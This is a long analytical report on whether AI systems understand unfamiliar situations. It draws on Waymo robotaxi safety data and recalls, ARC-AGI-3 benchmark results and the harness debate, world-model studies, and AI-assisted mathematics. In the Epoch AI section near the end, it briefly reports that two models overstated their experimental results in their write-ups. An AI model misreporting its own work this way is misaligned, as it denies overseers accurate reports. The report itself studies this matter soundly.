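Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the federal government. The human figures come from police records in the same counties, and cover only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Crash rates vary within a city, so Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human count because about 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and the taxis' rate of 0.67 would still be 74 per cent lower.

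| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

These counts include crashes regardless of fault, even those in which another driver ran into a taxi. The big reductions at junctions and around pedestrians probably come partly from sensors that monitor the road continuously. Avoiding such crashes also takes some ability to predict what other people will do next, so whatever world model the taxis contain seems to work well in common situations.

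An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports this finding. It examined Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024, excluding those too minor for an ordinary driver to report. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 remaining crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The rate for injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. Results varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the taxis had driven relatively little.

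The comparison with human drivers favours the taxis in some ways. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted. Half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes do less harm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82 per cent. This resolves most of the worry about empty cars. However, the data include almost no driving in snow, and Waymo has not driven far enough to give a separate figure for deaths.

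A more basic limitation is that the figures count crashes, not misjudgements, so they are a limited guide to how the taxis cope with unfamiliar situations. A taxi that drives past a stopped school bus and hits nobody adds to the miles but not to the crashes. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that such totals can serve as publicity that plays down odd cases and minor incidents. The totals pool every version of the software, so a fault that one release introduces and a later one removes barely shows. They also leave out freeways, where several of the worst misjudgements happened.

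### School buses

Drivers in every US state have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. A person who sees one and knows the reason for the rule can infer that children may be about to cross, that the bus may be hiding some of them, and that its driver is holding up traffic on purpose. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's taxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on while the arm was still out.

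Waymo explained why some of its robotaxis had moved off while waiting for school buses in a recall notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the taxis already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 then changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a taxi waiting for a school bus sometimes moved off to clear the path because it had determined that it was blocking another priority vehicle or, mistakenly, the bus itself.

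The first known case was on 22 September, when a taxi slowed to 5 miles an hour and then passed the bus. Engineers found the cause in October and changed the software so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a bus. They installed the change on all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo links the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The violations continued. By 1 December, Austin's school district had counted 20 citations since the start of the school year, and it told CBS News that the twentieth came after the announced fix (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said every car had the fix. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements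 and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

### Floods and a power cut

On 20 April 2026 an empty taxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Its software detected that the water might be too deep to cross but responded wrongly, slowing the taxi down without stopping it. A person who can't see the road under the water can infer that the car might float or stall even if it goes in slowly.

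Waymo's first remedy, on the same day, was to shrink the operating domain by limiting where and when its cars drive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes new weather restrictions and map changes that would keep the cars off fast roads likely to flood while the company developed a permanent fix. The cars' handling of deep water stayed the same for the time being. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its taxis were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports. Waymo's simulator can generate a flooded street on request, so its engineers had not simply failed to imagine floods.

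CBS News also mentions taxis that shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. A person who comes to a dead traffic light can see that the shop windows are dark too, and infer that the next few lights will be out and drivers will have to take turns. A power cut is also hard on a driverless fleet because many cars run into the same problem within minutes of each other, a difficulty that has little to do with understanding.

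### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began driving passengers on freeways in November 2025. In April 2026, six taxis in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into roadworks, five of them on a single day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes meant to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

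Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, described construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said that the car sped up (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Most drivers would have taken the signs, lights and police together to mean that people might be working on foot in the road ahead.

By 29 June, all 3,871 recalled cars had new software meant to recognise freeway roadworks better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in roadworks. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Waymo had already begun resuming freeway service on 25 June.

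Taxis were driving into closed lanes again by autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Kelety (2026) reports that on 6 November, the day after the three taxis entered roadworks, another tried to get past highway patrol cars conducting a traffic break, in which officers use their vehicles to hold back traffic. Even a driver who had never seen a traffic break would probably guess that the police had a reason for it and stay behind them.

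When California's regulators imposed the freeway ban on 11 November, they stressed that the new incidents had come after Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo then withdrew from freeways in other states too. On 19 November it filed a recall over closed freeway lanes but was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

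### An officer out of sight

The company filed another recall on the same day, over a collision on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies reports that a taxi stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the taxi moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there and that the order to stop still applied.

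This is a real case of the memory problem that Yamin and colleagues analysed, since a clear junction looks the same whether or not an officer has just told the traffic to wait. Waymo's cars combine sensor readings over time, so they have some form of memory. Either that memory did not retain the officer's order, or the order had too little influence on the car's driving once the officer was hidden. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November.

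In each of the recalls, people found the fault, decided what the car should have done, and changed either the software or the places where it could drive. No taxi learned on its own, from passing school buses, what a stop arm is for. The notices describe most of the remedies as software updates, which could mean retrained networks, new written rules or both, so an outsider can't tell whether the cars gained a broader concept or a narrow patch. Developers also correct most language models by retraining them between releases, so repair by engineers doesn't by itself distinguish the taxis from general models.

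### Seventy people for three thousand cars

In February 2026, by Waymo's count, the 70 or so remote assistants on duty at any time served 3,000 cars that together drove more than four million miles a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock amount to 11,760 hours of work a week, so each hour of an assistant's time covers about 340 miles of driving:

$$\frac{4{,}000{,}000 \text{ miles}}{70 \times 168 \text{ hours}} \approx 340 \text{ miles per hour of assistance.}$$

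Nobody can drive 340 miles through city traffic in an hour, so the assistants can't secretly be driving the fleet.

The calculation doesn't show how often the cars need help. If each request took a minute, assistants working without a break could answer one for about every six miles driven. If they were busy only 1 per cent of the time, there would be about one request every 570 miles. The same staff could therefore support cars that often can't make sense of the road or cars that rarely need help. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, how often their cars need help, and all of them refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

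The senator's investigation did find that half of Waymo's remote assistants work outside the United States and need only a local driving licence. It also found that Tesla's remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour, whereas remote staff at most of the companies only advise. Messages between car and assistant typically take a tenth to three tenths of a second each way, which is fast enough for a question about a blocked lane but could be too slow in an emergency.

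Advice can also make a car's behaviour worse. On 12 January 2026, two months after the school-bus fix, a taxi in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, reports in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that the car sent remote assistance a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. The companies had all told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and his report cites this case as a reason to doubt them.

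The software did well until it received the answer. It had stopped and identified the fact it most needed to check. A car that can do this represents, if only in a thin way, something about the limits of its own knowledge. But remote assistance helps only when the software registers that something is wrong, and nothing prompts a request if it mistakes a closed lane for an open one.

Remote staffing also depends on the cars needing help at different times. If a power cut caused one car in ten to send a request at once, 70 people would have to handle 300 requests. Waymo's safety figures therefore measure how the cars perform with remote staff, not how they would perform alone.

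### The thinner record of drones

Drones have no comparable record. Armed forces rarely publish how many missions their drones fly, how often the software loses a target or how often it hits the wrong one, so outsiders cannot work out an error rate. Even the degree of autonomy is hard to determine. In 2021 a United Nations panel on Libya reported that fighters had used weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, which their operators had programmed to attack without a data link. The panel did not establish whether any drone had selected a person to attack. A witness on the ground cannot tell a drone that picks its own target from one closing in on a target a person chose a minute earlier.

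When a person picks a strike drone's target, that person does most of the interpreting, including judging whether a figure near a vehicle is a soldier or a farmer. If the drone then hits the target, that shows it can track an image, but not that it can interpret one.

Racing drones at least have public results, but a race track contains almost nothing to interpret. The results therefore show how well the drones control their flight at speed, but very little about how they would handle unfamiliar situations.

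### Missing understanding or ordinary error

In June 2026, CNN found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis had allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres or struggled with obstacles that people handle instinctively. Waymo replied that the problems were largely isolated and that the overwhelming majority of rides were uneventful, Scripps News reports. One interpretation is that the cars don't understand situations, because they can detect cones, water and flashing lights but not grasp what these are there for. Another is that the cars make occasional mistakes, as all drivers do, but fewer of the kind that hurt people.

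The way the errors cluster suggests that the cars lack some understanding. Human drivers mostly miss signs separately, because one is tired and another is looking at a phone. The taxis run the same software, and five of them drove into roadworks in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. This looks like a gap that the whole fleet shares rather than a series of lapses. But the gap might be as small as a badly set priority, and Waymo blames priorities for the school-bus fault and for part of the freeway fault. A car might represent roadworks accurately and still drive into them because its software gave more weight to something else.

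Faults that return after a fix fit the same reading, since a patch for the cases engineers studied may fail on the next variation. But Waymo was also growing. Its recalls covered 3,067 cars in December 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026, and it began driving on freeways in more cities during the year. More cars encounter more roadworks, so incidents could recur even if the error rate per encounter fell. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports this pattern for crashes in Los Angeles, where accidents involving Waymo's cars tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per mile fell.

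The best evidence that people make the same mistakes comes from the school bus in Austin on 12 January. Three human drivers passed it after the taxi had stopped, a fourth passed it before the remote assistant replied, and a fifth followed the taxi through. The taxi was the first vehicle to stop and the only one known to have checked before moving. The five drivers may have been impatient, not looking or unsure of the law, so their behaviour doesn't prove that they had no concept of a school bus. The same behaviour in a self-driving car doesn't prove a lack of understanding either, without further evidence.

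That evidence is hard to get by watching traffic, partly because the record leaves out the encounters that went well. Austin's 20 citations would mean one error in ten if the taxis had met 200 stopped buses, and one in a thousand if they had met 20,000. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the recall notice gives neither that rate nor the number of buses the taxis had met. The incidents that become public are also a skewed sample, because people are more likely to film a taxi speeding through roadworks than one that correctly works out a strange scene.

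Even complete records may not reveal which internal model a car uses, because different models can produce the same behaviour. Suppose one car stops for a school bus because its software predicts that children may step out from behind it, and another stops because its network associates flashing red lights on a large yellow vehicle with braking. The two cars would usually behave identically. They would behave differently if the bus's lights failed while children were getting off, or if a film crew parked an empty bus with its lights flashing. Such scenes are rare, and when one occurs, outsiders don't know whether the car was trained on something similar in simulation. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to stage these scenes, change one feature at a time, and know what the system had been trained on.

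## Tests of whether AI can work out an unfamiliar world

Unlike people who test AI in city traffic, the designers of a game know all its rules, can put many players in exactly the same situation, and can keep the game unpublished so that no system has practised on it. *ARC-AGI-3* uses games of this kind, which players are given without explanation. When the ARC Prize Foundation released them in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading AI models scored below 1 per cent. By November, one model had scored 100 per cent.

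### How the games work

On each turn, the player gets one or more grids of coloured cells and a list of the inputs it may use. These vary by game and may include directions, clicks on a chosen cell, an undo button or an input specific to that game (*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, 2026). The player gets no instructions, but it sees its progress through the levels, so it learns that it has reached a goal when the next level appears. The levels of a game share their mechanics, but later ones add objects and constraints, which makes it hard to get far by luck.

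The score compares the number of actions the AI takes with the number people took. If the median person who finished a level took $h$ actions and the AI took $a$, the AI's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right).$$

On a level that takes the median person 20 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 100 per cent, one that needs 40 gets 25 per cent, and one that needs 200 gets 1 per cent. The maximum is 115 per cent, for 18 actions or fewer. An unfinished level gets nothing. Later levels count for more, and a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI completed, according to *VISTA* (2026). An AI must therefore finish every level to get a perfect total, but it doesn't have to match the median person on each one, because extra credit on one level can make up for a lower score on another.

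The human figures come from about 500 members of the public, whom the Foundation did not select for skill at puzzles. The Foundation originally used the second-best player on each level as its standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that switching to the median and raising the maximum together increased scores by only about half a percentage point.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that only moves that change the game count as actions in the scoring, however much computing the model does between them. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* points out that the models also aren't told how the Foundation will score them. The score therefore measures how much experience a player needs before it can play a game well, which is close to what "working out an unfamiliar world" means.

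### Why the first models failed

The Foundation examined 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43 per cent, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18 per cent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a failure in a game called cd82, where the player has to turn a paint container and dip it to copy a target picture. By its fourth step, Opus 4.7 had learned that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. But it never combined these facts into a model of the game that would have led it to line the container up before dipping it.

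The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 guessed that a game about combinations of keys might be Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and then wasted its actions on that theory. AI coding agents did much of this diagnosis. According to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation wrote a correct strategy for each game and asked the agents to compare the models' recorded reasoning with it.

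The models may have done poorly on the ARC games partly because they had trouble perceiving the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026), a test of rule discovery in text games, adapted five of the games by replacing the grid with a short string of characters. People were more efficient than the models on the original games but not on these versions. The paper calls the comparison crude because some of the puzzles are spatial by nature and don't translate into text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) likewise argues that perception, rather than planning, determines results on the ARC benchmark. The near-zero scores were therefore weak evidence that the models could not infer rules. Waymo's recall notices similarly leave unclear whether the taxis that drove into closed lanes failed to perceive the closures or failed to reason about them.

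### One model, two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that score but also reports one of 62.7 per cent for the same model on the same set of unpublished games.

The two scores come from different *harnesses*, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. In the Foundation's standard harness, the model can choose what notes to keep from turn to turn, but it loses any reasoning it doesn't write down. In the other, called the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's system keeps the model's reasoning between turns in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses the older parts of a long game instead of dropping them.

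| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter at its lowest reasoning setting than without the adapter at its highest. On this test, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The maze with secretly swapped controls showed the same thing on a tiny scale, since the network without memory couldn't use what it had just found out.

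The Foundation and OpenAI disagree about which harness is fairer. The Foundation wants all companies' models to play under identical, minimal conditions, and thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI replies that a benchmark always measures a model together with the software around it. It says its two changed settings better match real use and do not specifically target these games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* accepts OpenAI's general point but notes that the benchmark is meant to test the model alone.

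The adapter seems better for comparing models with people, because a person playing a game remembers what happened a minute ago without writing it down. But the standard harness makes it much harder than the adapter does to win without ever stating a rule, because each turn starts from only the new screen and whatever the model wrote. The 37-point gap between Astra's best scores with the two setups therefore roughly measures how much it could use but did not put into its notes.

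A harness can also contain so much human knowledge of a game that the score no longer measures the model's own ability. In tests with Duke University, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. This objection doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, because it only manages memory.

OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since done better in both harnesses, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has done better in the standard one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives newer models' scores in the standard harness, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists their highest scores.

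| Model | Standard harness | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The harness even changes the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads when models must rely on their notes, but GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher when they can keep their reasoning. Some models that do well on the Foundation's older puzzles do badly on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but 5.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The harness may explain part of that drop, but the drop still suggests that inferring a rule from finished examples is a different skill from finding one by experiment.

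### A shorthand for each game

The notes that Astra chose to carry forward are the most direct evidence that an AI can invent a model of an unfamiliar world, state it and act on it. The Foundation found that the notes recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation that Astra had made up for the game it was playing.

In a game called s5i5, coloured mechanisms on the screen change length or rotate when the player clicks controls elsewhere on the grid. One of Astra's notes listed the controls:

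`9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)`

The numbers 9 and 14 are colours, and the pairs in brackets are positions on the grid. The first entry appears to mean that a click at column 39, row 4 shortens the mechanism of colour 9, and the last that a click at column 59, row 11 lengthens the one of colour 14. Another note recorded the level, how far the mechanism had turned and how long each part was. A third was a plan:

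`extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`

This gives an order of operations: lengthen the colour-8 part to 3, pull the colour-10 part back to 2, then shorten the colour-8 part to 1. In a different game, wa30, Astra tracked a moving character with notes such as `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, which records the turn, the player's position, that it is carrying nothing, and the direction it faces.

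Astra's notes connect the controls to the state of the mechanisms, and that state to a sequence of moves. The earlier models did not make these connections in the paint game, although Opus 4.7 knew what two of the keys did. Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2 per cent in July 2026, had already done something similar. It translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The Foundation thought Astra's notes stood out for their precision and for how much they fit into a line.

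Astra's efficiency also suggests that its models of the games were right. At its maximum setting with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. A player with a faulty idea of a game would waste moves finding out where it was wrong. The Foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that has grasped the mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

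This evidence does not prove that the notes guide Astra's moves, because Astra sees the screen afresh each turn and could sometimes work out the right move without them. An experimenter could test this by altering a note between turns, for example by swapping the recorded positions of two controls, and checking whether Astra then clicks in the wrong place. The Foundation reports no such experiment. The notes probably do affect the moves, though, because the standard harness gives Astra no other way to carry a plan of several moves from one turn to the next.

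The evidence is stronger in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, where Astra could write and run programs. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for the rules of combat and another for the movements of the patrols. A fourth compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. These programs form a world model that anyone can read, whereas an outsider would have to infer a model hidden in a policy from a long series of choices. The results come from the model and its tools together, and the human testers had no such tools.

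Astra had learned from a great deal of human writing, where mazes, guards, rotation and length are all familiar ideas. It worked out which of these ideas applied to a strange screen, what their details were and how they fitted together, much as a person does when solving one of these games.

### What a solved game leaves open

A program that mastered unfamiliar tasks without practising on similar ones would count against Chollet's argument. Astra comes close, but it may have practised on similar games. The Foundation kept the test games unpublished, so Astra could not have memorised them. But the Foundation also published 25 games in the same style and has recorded more than a million plays, and a developer could easily make thousands of similar games for training.

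A result from a public contest makes this doubt more serious. Faisal reports that a team called Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent. Entries had to play a hidden set of games offline, on a single graphics processor, within nine hours. The score isn't directly comparable with Astra's, but it shows that a program built for the contest can do well in games it has never seen, so success there doesn't require a system that can also write legal briefs and prove theorems. A specialised system may therefore be able to discover goals and rules, provided that they all belong to one family of games.

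Jaeger can also answer that an ARC game is a small world in Savage's sense, even if the player doesn't know the rules, because it has 4,096 cells, a few inputs and a definite winning condition. But part of Jaeger's argument was that a program can't find out what is relevant unless someone has already limited the possibilities. The designers limited what could happen in the game, but Astra had to find out for itself which cells were controls, which were scenery and which were part of the goal.

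The Foundation does not regard Astra's score as proof of general intelligence. It points out that its games are closed-ended and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The games also don't advance until the player acts, so a model can think for minutes before it presses a key, and some have an undo button. A self-driving taxi approaching a police traffic break has a second or two to decide, and it can't undo an action it tries. The scoring rewards learning from few actions, but on a road a system would need to learn from even fewer, because some experiments are too dangerous to try even once.

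### Good predictions from a bad map

Before models could play such games, two studies led by Keyon Vafa showed that a network can predict well without a sound model of what it predicts. For the first, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and his colleagues trained networks of the type used in language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The training data contained no map, only where each trip began and ended and the turns in between. The networks learned to continue such lists, and nearly every turn they proposed was legal at that point.

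The usual check on such a network is whether its next turn is valid, and these networks passed. Vafa and colleagues added two harder checks:

- If two routes lead to the same junction, and the destination is the same, the network should accept the same continuations after both.
- If two routes lead to different places, the network should be able to tell them apart by what can come next.

The networks often failed these checks. The researchers reconstructed the street map that best matched the networks' directions, and it contained streets that do not exist, some of which passed over others at impossible angles.

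The faulty map made little difference until the researchers forced detours. With a detour at about one turn in a hundred, the network trained on the shortest routes went from completing nearly all its trips to completing about two thirds. Networks trained on random wandering coped better, presumably because their training covered more of the city.

The second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), moved from streets to planets. The researchers trained a network on simulated solar systems until it could predict orbits very accurately. Newton explained orbits with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them,

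$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

To test whether the network had organised its knowledge of orbits around Newton's law, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, then used a program to search for the simplest formula that fit its predictions. If the network had organised its knowledge this way, the search should have found the law. Instead, it found formulas that made no physical sense and that differed between samples of solar systems.

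Predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing about forces. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network that continues a curve of the right shape will predict correctly as long as nothing disturbs the planet. The network's errors appear when someone asks a new question, such as what the force is, or changes the situation, for example by adding another star. The test could miss a law that the network contains in a form that a little extra training fails to draw out. But the changing formulas at least show that the network did not use one law for every solar system.

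Both networks were small models trained on one kind of record, with no way to experiment. They weren't general agents, so their failures don't show that a model like Astra has the same fault. They also differ from a driverless car, which detects the road around it and has a map. But their failures do show that accurate predictions on ordinary cases can't establish that a machine has a sound model of its world. This applies to a driverless taxi with millions of uneventful miles. It would also apply to Astra's scores if they were the only evidence, but Astra's notes and programs can be checked against each game's actual rules.

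### Asking about the model directly

A better test would let a machine explore a world and then ask it questions that it did not know were coming. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (2025) introduced a set of problems on this plan, called AutumnBench. It has 43 small grid worlds. The player first explores one freely, with no goal and no score, and then gets a task in an altered version of it. There are 129 tasks of three types:

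1. Fill in part of a scene that the test has hidden.
2. Plan a series of actions to reach a given state.
3. Notice that one of the rules has changed.

A player that only learned a good routine during exploration would have trouble with all three tasks, since it couldn't know which one would come. Vafa's network would have trouble with detours here for the same reason it had trouble with them in New York. The researchers tested 517 people and three leading AI models, and the people did better. More computing power helped the models in some worlds but not in others.

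Those models are now several generations old, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent within six months, so the human lead on AutumnBench in 2025 is poor evidence about current models. AutumnBench's design is still useful because it separates abilities that a single game score combines. *DiG-bench* also separates them, by comparing how far a model gets when it is given the rules with how far it gets when it has to find them. A model that plays well only when given the rules can evidently plan, so it must be failing at discovery.

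Both tests still use small worlds whose rules somebody wrote down, which lets the researchers mark the answers. Nobody has a complete list of rules for a road junction, so a traffic version of AutumnBench would have to be limited to questions about particular changes, such as what will happen if the bus driver folds the stop arm away.

### New mathematics

Mathematics sets a higher standard for invention, because a solution to an open problem can't have been in the training data. One of OpenAI's results with Astra concerns prime numbers. Primes become rarer as numbers grow. Among numbers with a hundred digits, the average gap from one prime to the next is about 230, and it keeps growing without limit. Yet some pairs of primes stay close together however far one goes. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently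 reduced this to 240. With Astra's help, OpenAI reports, the figure is now 186, which means that

$$p_{n+1} - p_n \le 186$$

for infinitely many values of $n$, where $p_n$ is the $n$th prime. In a second result, about unusually large gaps, Astra improved part of a formula that had stood for more than 80 years.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, by Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge, is far more important, and it also bears on how an AI states a model. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*. Every line of the long version was exact, but no person could have read it to find out why the hypothesis is true. A machine can therefore state an idea completely without making it clear to people, and making it clear may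 take a separate effort.

These results rule out the claim that AI models can only repeat what people have already worked out. They are less informative about setting goals, since people had chosen the problems long before. They also come from a field where answers can be checked exactly and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Faisal reports the Foundation's view that leading models can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated those problems in formal terms. A self-driving car that meets a construction site on a freeway has no such formal statement of the problem, and producing one is most of the difficulty.

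### New methods for training AI

AI research falls between mathematics and driving. Its problems are fairly well defined, but ideas have to be tested in experiments that are slow, expensive and noisy. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a test of whether AI can do this work, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-devised one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments.

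GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. If the human method had raised a score from 40 to 60, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol's would have raised it to 43. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. This is a failure to state a theory correctly, and an ARC game would expose that kind of failure at once, because a player with a wrong theory stays on the same level.

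Two newer models did better, but neither fully solved the task. The human method was also already in their training data, so their results don't measure how well they could have invented it. Any test of invention stops working once that happens. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both came out before Astra, so some of the contrast with the prime-number results may come from the models' age rather than the difference between the two fields.

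The Foundation is preparing another benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. A machine that did well on it might still be of limited use in a car, because rare cases on the road, such as a police traffic break, usually require applying known ideas quickly.

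## Tests of whether machines model themselves

An agent in an unfamiliar place needs to know some things about itself as well as about its surroundings, such as how wide it is, what its movements do and which jobs are beyond it. The term "self-model" covers at least four kinds of knowledge:

- the state of one's own body, such as its position, speed and shape;
- what one's own actions will do;
- one's abilities and their limits;
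- what sort of agent one is, with which goals and habits.

A machine can have any of these without the others, and none of them implies consciousness. A phone tracks its own battery level, for example, but people don't take this as evidence that it has experiences. The tests below examine whether a machine's information about itself is accurate and where that information comes from.

### What a car represents of itself

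A driverless car has to calculate its own position and motion to steer. It doesn't need to discover its shape, because its makers measured it.

Some recent research designs also predict the car's motion. In *Latent-WAM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a driving network on a compressed encoding of images from three cameras and on the car's own speed, acceleration and route command (such as "turn left"). Given a few moments of both, the network had to predict how both would continue. Including the car's own state in the prediction raised the score on a standard planning test only slightly, from 89.0 to 89.3.

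The researchers remove this predictor once training is over. On the road, the system still receives the car's speed and acceleration and plans a path four seconds ahead, but it no longer predicts the scene. Even in training, the predictor learned how recorded drives continued, not what would have happened if the car had acted differently, so it did little to teach the system the effects of its own actions.

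A self-driving taxi recognizes its limits mainly through the requests for remote help that engineers designed into it. To measure how well it does this, a tester would need two figures that the companies don't publish: how often the taxi requests help in scenes it would have got wrong, and how often it does so in scenes it would have handled correctly.

### Robots that discover their bodies

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson published *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, about a four-legged robot that had to work out its own shape. Its software started with a list of the robot's parts but not how they fitted together. The robot made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated several simulated bodies that would have tilted in the same way. It then chose the movement for which the candidates' predictions differed most, since the result would rule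 out the most candidates. After repeating this several times, it used the best candidate to work out a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model of its body and found a different way to walk.

This robot had all three abilities that people claim for general agents, but only for one subject, its own body. It invented a model of its body, used the model to plan, and in a sense stated it, because an engineer could see the simulated body on a screen.

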